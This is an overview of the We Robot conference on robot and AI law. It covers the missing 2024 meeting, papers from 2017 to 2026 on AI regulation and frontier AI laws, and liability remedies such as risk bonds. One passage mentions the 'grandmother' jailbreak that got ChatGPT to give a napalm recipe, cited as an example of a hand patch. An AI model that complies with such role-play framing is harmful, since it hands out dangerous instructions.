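# We Robot 2024: the year without a conference, and what the series said about AI in 2023, 2025 and 2026

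## The 2024 gap and the meeting Yale hosted in 2017

We Robot is a yearly peer-reviewed conference on the law and policy of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). It first met in Miami in 2012 and brings together lawyers, engineers, philosophers, social scientists and artists. The annual conference did not take place in 2024. The only event with the name that year was We Robot Europe, a one-day meeting in Berlin that the organisers do not count among the annual conferences. Yale Law School has hosted the conference once, in 2017, through its Information Society Project, a centre that studies law, technology and society.

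### Founders and format

Law professors Michael Froomkin (University of Miami), Ryan Calo (University of Washington) and the late Ian Kerr (University of Ottawa) started the series. Thomasen and Dunn (2026) credit all three in *We Robot 2025*, their introduction to a journal issue of conference papers, but the University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* page names only Froomkin as founder. According to the technology journalist Wendy Grossman, who has written about every meeting except 2014's in her column net.wars, the three wanted lawyers and engineers to think early about the conflicts robots would cause.

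Despite its name, We Robot also covers AI. Grossman recalls that participants at the first meeting asked what difference robots make. By 2019, participants had decided that the more immediate danger was AI, which one of them called a "pile of math that does some stuff". When the University of Ottawa invited papers for 2020, it defined robots broadly enough to include AI.

Unusually, authors at We Robot mostly do not present their own papers. Reviewers choose papers from anonymous abstracts, and the organisers post the full texts before the meeting for everyone to read (a month before, in Ottawa's plan for 2020). A discussant assigned to respond to the paper opens the session. The rules for the Yale meeting, which Froomkin posted on his blog, gave the discussant at most ten minutes to summarise and criticise the paper and the author at most five to reply. The discussant then moderated a group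 discussion for the rest of the session. People who bring a robot or an artwork present it themselves.

Many of the papers are unfinished, and Froomkin likes it that way. Writing from the 2023 meeting, on a later page of *Category Archives*, he said he enjoyed drafts more than "fully baked papers", where comments come too late to matter. The paper discussed at the conference can therefore differ from the article published a year later, sometimes in its main claim, as happened with one of the Yale papers.

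### The missing year

The 2024 entry in Grossman's *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (net.wars, 2026) reads "No conference." She explains that the pandemic had pushed the 2020 meeting from April to September, and the organisers skipped 2024 to return to April. She gave the same account a year earlier, at the end of net.wars' *Catoptromancy*.

She is the only source for this reason. She describes her histories as personal impressions that do not speak for the conference, and Froomkin gave no explanation when he posted the *We Robot 2025 Call for Papers*. The dates are consistent with her explanation, though. The 2023 meeting ended in Boston on 30 September. The organisers had wanted proposals five or six months before the spring meetings of 2017 and 2020, so an April 2024 conference would have needed proposals within weeks of the Boston meeting. Waiting until April 2025 meant having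 no conference in 2024, but it left the usual time for writing and review.

The numbering of the meetings confirms that there was none in 2024. Boston University School of Law's *We Robot 2023* page calls that year's meeting the twelfth, which fits one meeting a year from 2012. Thomasen and Dunn count the April 2025 meeting in Windsor, Ontario, as the thirteenth. The fourteenth was in Berlin in April 2026, according to the *We Robot 2026 Call for Papers* from its organiser, the German association Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS). The *We Robot 2027* page of the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI announces the fifteenth for next April.

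| Meeting | Year | Host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2012 | University of Miami |
| 2 | 2013 | Stanford |
| 3 | 2014 | University of Miami |
| 4 | 2015 | University of Washington |
| 5 | 2016 | University of Miami |
| 6 | 2017 | Yale |
| 7 | 2018 | Stanford |
| 8 | 2019 | University of Miami |
| 9 | 2020 | University of Ottawa (online) |
| 10 | 2021 | University of Miami |
| 11 | 2022 | University of Washington |
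| 12 | 2023 | Boston University, with the MIT Media Lab |
| none | 2024 | no annual meeting |
| 13 | 2025 | University of Windsor |
| 14 | 2026 | RAILS, Berlin |
| 15 | 2027 | University of Oxford (planned) |

We Robot Europe is the most likely cause of confusion, because Miami's list of past conferences includes it as the 2024 entry. RAILS (2024) announced it in March of that year as a one-day exchange between American and European scholars, in cooperation with We Robot, and expected members of the We Robot programme committee to attend. The event was to fall at the start of the new European Parliament's term, and RAILS wanted to use it to compare how the United States and the European Union regulate robotics. It took place on 17 October. Leiden University's *ERC Safe & Sound Project attends WE ROBOT Europe* (2024) reports that the university's doctoral candidate Mohammed Raiz Shaffique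 presented a draft there on how scientific evidence enters EU robot policy. Clemens Danda, Susanne Rönnecke and Carolin Kemper wrote a conference report for the European Review of Private Law (2024).

RAILS has described that day inconsistently. *The WeRobot will come to Berlin* calls October 2024 the "first European edition", while the later RAILS conference site calls 2026 the "first full European edition". The word "full" probably explains why the earlier event has no number.

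### Yale, 31 March and 1 April 2017

The sixth We Robot was free to attend, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's listing. It effectively began a day early with a symposium on the social effects of robotics, held about ninety minutes' drive away. Brown University's *SIROS 2017* page dates the symposium to 30 March. Froomkin was ill and missed the conference for the first time. He withdrew a paper and watched the live stream.

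The organisers had asked that year for "solutions", meaning papers with a practical or normative proposal. The first day's six panels dealt mainly with technical and theoretical problems, and the second day's five with regulation. Four law students drove eight hours from Ottawa to attend, and some of them wrote up their highlights in the University of Ottawa's *The current and emerging legal, social, and ethical issues from robotics*. One of the four, Suzie Dunn, later introduced the Windsor papers with Thomasen.

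The 2017 paper most relevant to today's AI was Amanda Levendowski's *How Copyright Law Creates Biased Artificial Intelligence*. People usually blame biased AI on biased data. Levendowski asked why developers use such data and found part of the answer in copyright. AI systems learn from copies of human works, many of which are protected by copyright, so a developer who copies them without permission risks a lawsuit. It is safer to train on data that is easy to get and unlikely to bring a claim, even when its bias is well known.

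Her most vivid example is the email archive of Enron, the Texas energy company that collapsed amid a fraud investigation. According to Authors Alliance's *Amanda Levendowski on Fair Use for Fairer AI* (2018), researchers had used the emails to study gender bias and power, so nobody could take them for a neutral sample of how people write. Levendowski also argued that copyright helps decide who gets to build AI, because a company such as Facebook can train on its users' messages and photos or buy data, while a newcomer can do neither.

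The draft's title described only a problem, but the title included a solution by the time the *Washington Law Review* published the article in 2018. In *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, Levendowski (2017) proposed fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If courts treated training as fair use, developers could draw on a wider and better range of works. She argued that the values behind the doctrine already match the aim of reducing bias.

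In *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), the machine-learning research company Fast Forward Labs accepted the legal analysis but argued that fair use, though it might reduce bias, would be very unlikely to fix it, since there is no reason to think that recent textbooks, for instance, are any less biased than Wikipedia. This objection seems right. Fair use widens what developers may copy, but they still have to want better data and be able to recognise it. Levendowski's own account allows for this. A review in Jotwell, the online law journal Froomkin founded, notes that she traces the choice of biased data partly to the developers' own biases. The objection weakens the cure in her published title more than it weakens her diagnosis of the incentive.

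A second group of papers dealt with machines that share control with a person. Marc Canellas, Rachel Haga and their co-authors asked how to regulate these hybrids, and Tracy Pearl, on the same panel, discussed regulating driverless cars. In net.wars' *Have robot, will legislate*, Grossman reports that, according to Canellas, most US states hold the driver liable. That rule is simple, but it fits partial automation badly because neither the driver nor the manufacturer should be liable for every crash. Drivers cannot test a car's software for defects, so blaming them for a hidden fault seems unfair. Yet a driver who orders the car out into a blizzard has made a choice and may deserve blame.

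Grossman concluded from these discussions that half-automated systems may be more dangerous than fully automated ones. A partly automated car requires drivers to watch it for long stretches with nothing to do, which people are bad at. She expected the problem to grow, because drivers in 2017 could fall back on thousands of hours of practice when they had to take over, while a generation raised on cars that park themselves would have much less. At the Brown symposium, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had voiced a related worry that the greatest threat from AI in general might come from immature systems that are good at perception and control but poor at abstract reasoning.

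Florence So, one of the Ottawa students, had worked in IT and design, and she was struck by the speakers' account of a gap between the engineers who design aircraft systems and the pilots who use them. Once an unwanted behaviour is deep in the architecture, engineers can hardly remove it without disturbing everything else, so the remaining option is to train pilots to avoid it. She thought law had the same timing problem. Engineers build to technical standards, policymakers do not know what the engineers are building, and by the time the two groups talk it is often too late to go back. She wanted them to define the problem together at the start, "policy by design, so to speak", but admitted that this would be hard in practice.

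In *Feminist Perspectives on Drone Regulation*, Kristen Thomasen argued that regulators had defined the problem too narrowly. Drone rules dealt mostly with safety, and when privacy came up, the standard story was of a drone spying on a teenage girl sunbathing. The law professor Margot Kaminski had criticised the popularity of that story in an article, and Thomasen built on her criticism. She argued that the story is paternalistic because it treats privacy as a kind of physical protection for young women, and that it hides the imbalance of information between the people who fly drones and the people below. A rule written with the sunbather in mind could leave that imbalance in place. Thomasen also wanted regulators and manufacturers to ask whether drones burden some marginalised groups more than others.

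In *Sporting Chances*, Karen Levy and Meg Leta Jones looked to professional sport for evidence about automated enforcement. They compared how officials decide whether a tennis ball is out, review football plays on video and deal with golfers who break the rules, and they looked at the argument about whether a machine should call baseball's strike zone (the area a pitch must cross to count as a strike). They treated each sport as a small legal system whose culture and market determine whether automation is welcome. In all four, they found the idea of a "sporting chance", meaning that rules are not absolute and athletes should have some room to influence how officials apply them.

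The audience carried this over to traffic law and asked why automated speeding and parking tickets make people cringe. Marshall Jeske, another of the students, reported their answer that a strict rule is only one part of a legal system and works alongside principles and standards that are much harder to automate. A good baseball umpire, for instance, widens the strike zone when one team leads by twenty runs, to help end the game. The example is a little too easy, because few people mind leniency in a hopeless game. A police officer with the same latitude can use it to favour some drivers over others, which is one reason people want automated enforcement.

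On regulating AI as a whole, Grossman found that the Yale discussions, more than those of earlier years, reflected public anxiety instead of raising worries of their own. Estimates of the share of jobs at risk from automation ranged from 9% to 47%, and several groups had just published proposals for governing AI, including one for a dedicated regulator to ensure that algorithms are fair. Her main conclusion from the meeting was that AI would need many different approaches. She also saw a risk that well-meaning lawmakers would get the rules badly wrong, which We Robot's founders had set out to prevent.

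Participants did not resolve the harder questions of how much governments should delegate to private companies, whose ethics engineers should build in, and how a state can regulate a company that operates on a larger scale than the state does. Grossman added the question of how to embed ethics in a machine when the threat comes from its maker.

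## Rules for AI makers before harm occurs

Participants at Yale had left open how much governments should delegate to private companies. At Windsor in April 2025, four specialists in privacy law, including Hartzog and Richards, argued in *Against AI Half Measures* that American lawmakers were delegating far too much. They said that industry had led most US policy on AI so far, and that lawmakers should ban some systems outright.

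### Half measures and bans

They use "half measure" to mean a policy too weak for the risks of AI. They find four common kinds: transparency, technical fixes such as reducing bias, ethical principles that companies write for themselves, and giving individuals more control over their data.

Transparency alone fails because seeing inside a system gives nobody the power to change it. A company can also publish so much that the damaging part is hard to find, leaving the public to search for it and interpret it. Rules against bias can be just as weak. A 2023 California law requires an inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use, with a description of the measures against bias, "if any". An agency with no safeguards can apparently comply by reporting none. A company gives up little by adopting ethical principles that nobody can enforce, and individual control only lets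 people choose among the options a company offers.

The four think transparency and bias reduction are worth keeping as part of a stronger law. They are most critical of voluntary ethics codes, which they call ineffective. Hartzog (2023) had already made the argument to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee, saying that "a checklist is no match for the staggering fortune" that companies can make from people's data.

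The best argument from Hartzog and his co-authors is that an accurate system is, if anything, more dangerous, because it is more useful to anyone who wants to track or control people. Critics of facial recognition often point out that it misidentifies some groups more than others, but that criticism suggests better accuracy would solve the problem. At Windsor, Cynthia Khoo of the Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, used the phrase "predatory inclusion" for the way that improving a system's accuracy exposes people to new risks of being targeted, according to the net.wars column of the same name.

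If that is right, lawmakers have to ask whether a system should exist before they ask how to make it safer. The four write that Maryland's 2024 law on police use of facial recognition may contain real limits but also legitimises the practice. They accept that people can reasonably disagree about facial recognition, but they reject the assumption that AI systems are inevitable, because people build them and can prohibit them. Short of a ban, they propose design rules, a right for individuals to sue, and duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

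Sue Glueck, an independent scholar, objected that the paper, written in 2024, was out of date in referring to the "US and its allies" as promoters of transparency and accountability. She did not dispute the case for bans. Hartzog replied that if he were writing now, he would acknowledge that some governments, as well as Silicon Valley, see AI as a tool to destroy institutions.

His reply creates a bigger problem for the paper than the dated phrase did, because a ban on face surveillance needs a government that will apply it to its own police. The proposals that hold up best depend least on the national government, such as state laws and private lawsuits. Hartzog has since gone further. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) reports that he and the law professor Jessica Silbey argue that the design of AI systems is itself incompatible with institutions such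 as universities, a free press and the rule of law.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act already bans some AI practices outright. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked* lists prohibited practices as one of the Act's three categories of AI systems. We Robot (2026) opened its Berlin programme with a paper by Irmak Erdogan on where public-safety robots fall in that scheme, from limited risk to prohibited use.

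### A law built around intended purpose

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, told the Boston meeting that the EU Act had a different weakness because its drafters had designed it for an older kind of AI. Legislators were still negotiating the Act at the time. Claire Boine was a doctoral candidate in law at Ottawa, and David Rolnick is a computer scientist at McGill.

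The European Commission based its 2021 draft on product-safety law, which starts from what a product is for. The draft defined a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. That purpose helped determine whether the system counted as high-risk and, if so, how the provider had to test it, how accurate it had to be and how long to keep its logs. This approach works for software that sorts job applications, because a tester knows what to look for, but not for a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI had released ten months before the draft and which had no particular purpose.

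Boine and Rolnick argue that nobody in the supply chain for such a model could comply. The developer would need training data suited to the people the system will eventually be used on, but would not know who they are. The user, perhaps a school, court or town hall, would know the people but lack the training data and expertise. Boine and Rolnick expect some users to break the law and others to avoid such models in high-risk settings. A few might adapt the model properly, but most public bodies could not afford to.

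Boine and Rolnick also thought the draft relied too heavily on clean data as a safeguard. Researchers had taken a drug-discovery model, reversed the setting that steered it away from toxicity, and obtained 40,000 possible chemical weapons, even though nothing was wrong with the data. Of the eight harms Boine and Rolnick list, from libel to weapons of mass destruction, they thought stricter data rules might reduce only bias, and they doubted even that.

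EU legislators struggled to close the gap. In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed to exempt general-purpose systems. Six months later it proposed to cover them, but to let providers avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, it left the details for later. The European Parliament then added duties for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks.

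Boine and Rolnick considered Parliament's version a clear improvement, but thought nobody could yet meet some of its requirements, such as "appropriate levels" of predictability. They argued that no tester can try every input in every context, and that a test result may be out of date the next day because developers keep updating their models. They still did not want lawmakers to lower the standard. They wrote that companies should release these systems once they are "proved to be safe". Given what they say about testing, this would have kept every general-purpose model of 2023 off the market, though they do not say so.

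Boine and Rolnick's actual proposals were much milder. They wanted providers to publicly disclose what they call hand patches, which block a particular prompt but leave the underlying weakness in place. A developer might use one, for example, after a user obtained a recipe for napalm by asking ChatGPT to imitate a late grandmother who used to recite it at bedtime. Boine and Rolnick also wanted a public incident database, like those in aviation, to which victims could report, and a way for industry whistleblowers to reach the EU's AI Office.

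Hartzog and his co-authors might well classify most of this as transparency. But Boine and Rolnick have a good reason for it, since the draft relied on companies to assess their own risks. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned of catastrophe while Meta played the danger down, although the three were building similar systems. If a company that reports more risk has to wait longer to sell its model, the rules favour the companies that see the least risk. A public record of incidents would let outsiders check those assessments.

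Boine and Rolnick wanted the database to cover harm to society as well, since AI can do great damage through small effects on very many people. *Taking Scale Seriously in Robotics and AI Law*, by Hartzog and Mark McKenna, had opened the meeting with the subject of scale, with Katie Creel as discussant. Margot Kaminski was the discussant for Boine and Rolnick. Thomasen had used Kaminski's criticism of the sunbather story at Yale. Boine and Rolnick's paper shared a double session with one on the EU's approach to liability (We Robot, 2023).

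The final Act fixed part of the problem with separate rules for general-purpose models. *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes the Act's definition, which covers a model that can perform many distinct tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A provider can therefore no longer avoid the rules by declaring a narrow purpose. The article still argues that there is a conceptual gap at the core of the Act's approach to these models.

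### What an open model leaves closed

Lawmakers can also misjudge the technology by treating a model as one thing. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) say in *Untangling AI Openness* that this has happened in the debate over "open" AI. In ordinary software, openness mostly means that anyone can read the source code. An AI system also depends on chips, electricity, training data, human labour and weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). Different companies control these parts, and each part can be more or less open.

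*Unbundling AI Openness* was the paper's title at Windsor, where Bianca Wylie of Digital Public was the discussant. The published version compares leading models part by part. Three of the four models below are commonly called open.

| Part | DeepSeek R1 | Meta Llama 4 | Nvidia Nemotron-4 340B | Anthropic Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | private | private | partly open | private |
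| Training code | private | private | permissive licence | private |
| Training hardware | disclosed | disclosed | disclosed | private |
| Code to run the model | public | public | public | private |
| Hardware to run it | on the market | on the market | on the market | private |
| Weights | public, permissive licence | public, restricted licence | public, permissive licence | private |
| Operating records | private | private | private | private |

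R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is only partly open. A university with enough chips can download the weights, run the model and retrain it for its own purposes, but it cannot check the training data for bias or copyrighted work, repeat the training, or see how other people use the model.

The right rule for R1 therefore depends on the worry. A regulator concerned about copyright needs disclosure of the training data, and the public weights are little help. For criminal misuse, the weights matter most, because DeepSeek cannot recall or repair copies that other people hold. A government worried about foreign rivals may do better to restrict chips. The weights are of limited use without the hardware to run them, so export controls on chips can partly restrict the use of R1 even though its weights are public.

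Some proposals look worse when examined this way. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would ban imports of Chinese AI, but Nobel and colleagues point out that stopping the spread of weights already online would require invasive surveillance. They make a similar point about SB 1047, the California bill that would have required developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to keep safeguards working after release. Developers can't do that once strangers have copied the weights, so in practice the bill would have stopped some open releases.

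The scheme helps with copyright, competition and public purchasing. A government could, for example, demand open documentation from a supplier whose model stays private. The scheme helps less with the most serious risks. If a model could help someone build a weapon, the most important decision is whether to release its weights, which is close to the yes-or-no choice the authors wanted to avoid. They acknowledge that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has spread.

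### Compatible rules and audits

Companies that sell AI in many countries complain instead that the rules differ from place to place. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), from CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI, describes governments and standards bodies producing rules so fast that companies and public bodies are confused. It proposes "interoperability", a computing term for systems that work together. The EU Act is one candidate for a common model, and Teichmann, a Swiss-based lawyer, thinks its provisions on general-purpose AI can serve as a global benchmark.

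In September 2023 Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told a parliamentary committee that interoperability with European rules was essential because it would help Canadian companies sell abroad. His AI bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

Raso, in *Interoperable AI Regulation*, distrusts the goal of interoperability. She traces the idea to its technical origins and finds that it favors harmony over discord and consistency over plurality. Engineers may want that in a computer network, but she thinks it suits a democratic legislature badly. She sees a statute as a "boundary object", something different communities can all use even though each understands it differently. They have to argue about what it means, and managing that argument is part of the law's job.

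She says her objection applies more to statutes than to the detailed regulations beneath them. That leaves room for a compromise in which parliaments disagree about what to permit but regulators agree on forms and test methods. Companies would then avoid some of the cost of fragmentation.

Canada also had to decide whose rules to match. Teresa Scassa, the discussant for the panel that included Raso's paper and the one on half measures, said that Canada had been trying to straddle two "digital empires", the US and the EU, before its "very ugly breakup" with the US. Compatibility can put rights at risk. In her own research, Khoo warned that an agreement Canada and the US were negotiating to share data between their police forces could let American police surveil Canadians at home, in breach of Canada's constitutional protections.

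A year later in Berlin, a panel on AI safety and assurance covered inspection. David Atkinson and Paul Ohm presented *Revealing AI's Latent Rulebook*. Leah Davis, AJung Moon and Dominic Martin presented a scoping review of system integration audits, which they describe in their title as a step towards "a new class" of AI evaluation. A scoping review surveys the research on a subject to find what exists and where the gaps are. A third paper made a case for negligence in AI agents.

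Hartzog was an apt discussant because he and his co-authors had listed audits among the procedures that companies turn into box-ticking. They had not rejected audits altogether, but they wanted to know how seeing more would lead to understanding, and understanding to change. An audit passes that test if a bad result obliges someone to repair or withdraw the system.

### The frontier AI laws

Several governments have written rules for the most capable models. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Dipshan notes in *‘General Purpose’ AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act* that older models have until 2 August 2027. Providers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing the models and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes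 such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

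The federal government has instead proposed a voluntary framework. An executive order of June 2026 calls for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that it amounts to one in practice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Anthropic could withdraw them because it keeps its weights private, whereas DeepSeek could not have withdrawn R1 after publishing its weights.

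We Robot has discussed the EU Act much more than the American laws. The openness paper mentions SB 1047 mainly in a footnote. Of the state bills, Hartzog and his co-authors look most closely at those from Connecticut and Colorado, which deal with discrimination by systems that make decisions about people. SB 53 and the RAISE Act had both passed by the time of the Berlin meeting, but no title on the programme names either one. The executive order came two months after the meeting.

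Still, the half-measures argument is useful for judging SB 53. A developer writes its own safety framework, which looks like the self-imposed standard the four authors distrust. But the state can penalise a developer that breaks its framework, so the framework has some legal force. The weakness is that a cautious company binds itself more tightly than a careless one, much as Boine and Rolnick feared in Europe.

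The papers openly disagree about catastrophic risk. Boine and Rolnick include weapons of mass destruction among the harms the law must address. Hartzog and his co-authors call AI-driven extinction a "red herring" that distracts from present harm. They quote Hartzog as saying that if AI ever does existential harm, industry will drive it, with governments contributing or "asleep at the wheel". That is a plausible view of who would be to blame, but it is no reason to give the danger a low priority. They ask whether a particular system should exist at all, and the same question applies to a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon.

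The papers are least useful on compute thresholds. Boine and Rolnick mention that Parliament wanted the AI Office to issue guidelines on what counts as a large training run, but suggest no figure. Nobel and his co-authors discuss computing power at length as something a few companies own and governments can restrict at the border, but they don't address how much of it should trigger a legal duty.

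Boine and Rolnick object that the result of a test before release can be out of date the next day. Their objection applies to the 30-day window in the executive order as well as to the EU's tests. A regulator who takes it seriously would have to keep testing after release, which is possible while the developer still runs the model and much harder once the weights are public.

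## Liability and remedies after harm occurs

Even a regulator who keeps testing a model after release will miss some harms. The law then has to establish who is liable for them and what the injured person gets.

### The nearest human

At We Robot in April 2016, Madeleine Clare Elish described how, after an accident, a person often takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. She called that person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, although a car's crumple zone protects people and here a person takes the damage. We Robot's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* (2016) announced the session, with Rebecca Crootof as discussant.

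Airline pilots are the standard example of people held responsible for an automated system. According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but US aviation rules make the pilots legally responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently agreed. The published version of *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies several well-known accidents and their press coverage, so its evidence is more about how the public assigns blame than about how judges award damages.

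The idea keeps coming up at the conference. Grossman recalled it in net.wars (2018) after a driver died in a Tesla on autopilot. At the 2025 workshop, participants discussed a self-driving car that kills a cyclist. In net.wars, Grossman expected everyone involved to blame someone else and thought the human driver was the most likely to end up responsible. Blaming the driver could also hurt the cyclist's family, because a driver usually has far less money than a carmaker.

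### A negligence claim against an AI agent's maker

Some lawyers think existing law can already identify the right defendant. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that today's AI agents are more like ordinary products than people assume. He was answering calls for sweeping reform, including proposals to make AI systems legal persons.

At We Robot 2023 in Boston, Igor Vuletic and Ivan Koprivcic asked who is liable when an autonomous robot surgeon makes a mistake, with Nicholson Price as discussant. The human surgeon standing beside the robot is an obvious "crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A common economic answer is to put liability on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost, which could be the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon, depending on the mistake. *AI Risk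 Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) cites Price, among others, for this rule. Papyshev and his co-authors doubt that courts can identify that party, because AI systems are so opaque.

Veronica Paternolli and Ryan Calo's Berlin paper on negligence in AI agents was titled *Protocols as Custom* in the preliminary version of We Robot's *Conference Program* (2026). In negligence law, custom is an industry's usual practice, which courts treat as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The title suggests that protocols, the shared technical rules by which software systems interact, could serve as that evidence for AI agents. In the final programme, "a case for negligence" had become "a contingent case", so Paternolli and Calo had apparently grown more cautious.

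Suppose a baker tells an AI agent to reorder nut-free flour as cheaply as possible. The agent switches to a new supplier, misses an allergen warning and buys flour with traces of nuts. A customer with a nut allergy eats a cake and ends up in hospital. Bad advice from a chatbot would have done no harm until the baker acted on it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) identifies an agent's ability to change the state of the world itself as the main difference between the two technologies.

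To win a negligence claim against the company behind the agent, the customer has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty means the company had to take care not to hurt people like her. She has never used the agent, so the company may deny owing her a duty. An article from the Institute for Law & AI proposes that courts settle this point with clear rules that favour injured people, without a long inquiry into the facts of each case. The baker, as the person closest to the harm, also owes the customer a duty.

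Breach means that the company failed to take reasonable care. This is probably the hardest step, because nobody has settled what a careful AI agent does, and experts may be unable to explain why this one chose the flour. Paternolli and Calo's argument would apply here. If other companies' agents follow a protocol that makes them ask before changing suppliers, the customer can show that this company left that requirement out, and she doesn't have to explain what went on inside the model.

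Custom is a flawed standard of care because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although carrying one was not yet customary. AI companies write many of the protocols for agents, so if judges treated those protocols as a complete definition of care, the industry would set the limits of its own liability. The discussant, Hartzog, distrusts standards that companies write for themselves.

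To prove causation, the customer must show that the missing step made a difference. It made none if the baker would have approved the new supplier without reading the warning. The harm must also have been foreseeable, and the company may argue that nobody could have predicted how the agent would miss an allergen warning. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, the same Institute article, rejects this defence on the ground that opacity and unpredictability result from developers' own choices. That seems right for the flour, because a company that sells an agent for buying food can foresee an allergic reaction without knowing how the model will go wrong. The article still calls for courts to examine the facts closely when deciding breach and causation, so that liability does not spread too far.

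Damage is easy to prove when someone has a hospital bill. If the agent had merely bought forty sacks too many, the baker would have lost only money, and American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. The parties are then left with their contract, which the AI company wrote. This limit is serious because *AI Agents and the Law* expects online commerce, worth over $20 trillion, to be a common use for agents.

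The baker might turn instead to agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that agency law is not yet adequate for AI agents, because these agents have "shadow principals" behind them in addition to the user. She wants to keep agency law's tools but adapt them.

### What Europe proposed and gave up

The EU tried to make such claims easier to prove. In a paper for the 2023 conference in Boston, with Kaminski as discussant, Beatriz Botero Arcila asked whether the European approach to liability would give redress when AI violates fundamental rights. Under this approach, a revised Product Liability Directive would make producers pay for harm caused by defective products without proof of fault. A new AI Liability Directive would help people who had to prove fault by creating a "rebuttable presumption of causality". Once a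 claimant had shown carelessness, a court could presume that it had led to the AI system's output unless the company proved otherwise.

The EU has since abandoned the AI Liability Directive, which Papyshev and colleagues attribute to a lack of political will. They argue that victims can now go uncompensated under the remaining rules. A producer may argue that the product was not defective because the harmful behaviour was impossible to remove when the product went on sale. A fault-based claim may then fail because the victim cannot prove what happened inside the system. The outlook is worse still for Botero Arcila's question, because product liability mainly compensates physical injury and damaged property, which is little help to someone wrongly refused a visa by an automated system.

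Yet existing law was enough in one of the cases that Papyshev and his co-authors describe. Google's Gemini wrongly named a Brazilian, Marcelo Tavares, as the owner of an online betting site. He had recommended seven video games in an interview, and the site is called 7Games. Google said it had only gathered public information, but a court in Niterói held the company directly liable and awarded him R$20,000, about $4,000. The court did not need to explain how Gemini works, because the false statement was visible in its output. Existing law works less well when the only evidence of the fault is inside the model.

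### Risk bonds

A person who wins in court still gets nothing from a company that cannot pay. Lawfare calls this AI's "judgment-proof problem" and says it also weakens deterrence, because a company has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it can afford. Papyshev and his co-authors propose setting the money aside in advance. Their plan, which Stanisław Tosza discussed in Berlin, copies the catastrophe bonds that insurers have sold since the 1990s to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

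The developer chooses a bad outcome for the bond to cover and writes the exact trigger into the terms. An independent auditor rates how well the developer manages its risks, without trying to predict accidents. Investors buy the bond, and a third party holds their money in escrow. If the trigger event does not happen during the bond's life, investors get their money back with a premium. If it does, the money goes to the victims without a long lawsuit.

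The size of the premium is supposed to make developers careful. Let *p* be the chance that the trigger event happens, *R* the return on the bond and *r* the return on a safe investment. In a competitive market, investors must find the two equally attractive:

(1 − *p*) × *u*(*R*) = *u*(*r*)

Here *u* is the value that an investor puts on a return, and losing everything counts as zero. If the safe investment pays 4% and *p* is 5%, even an investor who doesn't mind risk will want about 9.5% on the bond. If *p* is 10%, that investor will want nearly 16%. The investors in the model dislike risk, so they would want more. A developer that makes its system safer lowers *p* and can borrow at a lower rate.

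The paper also concludes that disclosure lowers the premium, because investors who understand a system better worry less about extreme results. This assumes the disclosure contains no bad news. A developer that revealed an alarming finding would pay a higher premium.

The trigger is a bigger problem. The proposal lets each developer define its own trigger, on the expectation that investors will demand a higher return if it is too weak. But investors lose their money when the trigger event happens, so they should welcome a trigger that almost nothing can set off. In the paper's own equations, the more extreme the harm has to be, the lower the return that investors accept. A developer can therefore save money by covering less, at the victims' expense. A legal minimum would help, but the paper rejects any fixed list of triggers because it would soon be out of date.

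Papyshev and his co-authors leave predictable accidents to ordinary insurance, so the baker's customer would probably have to seek compensation there. They also set aside the debate about human extinction and concentrate on today's systems. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes similar bonds for the extreme risks of frontier AI. It suggests that developers might buy this protection voluntarily, since several already face lawsuits over mental illness and deaths.

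### Deleting or recalling a model

A regulator can also order the deletion of a model or algorithm built from unlawfully obtained data, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had deceptively collected Facebook users' data. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025), the FTC has used it in at least nine settlements since. Hutson and Winters (2022) presented an early draft of their paper on the remedy, *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, at We Robot in 2022. Lee presented her more critical paper in Windsor, where Scassa was the discussant.

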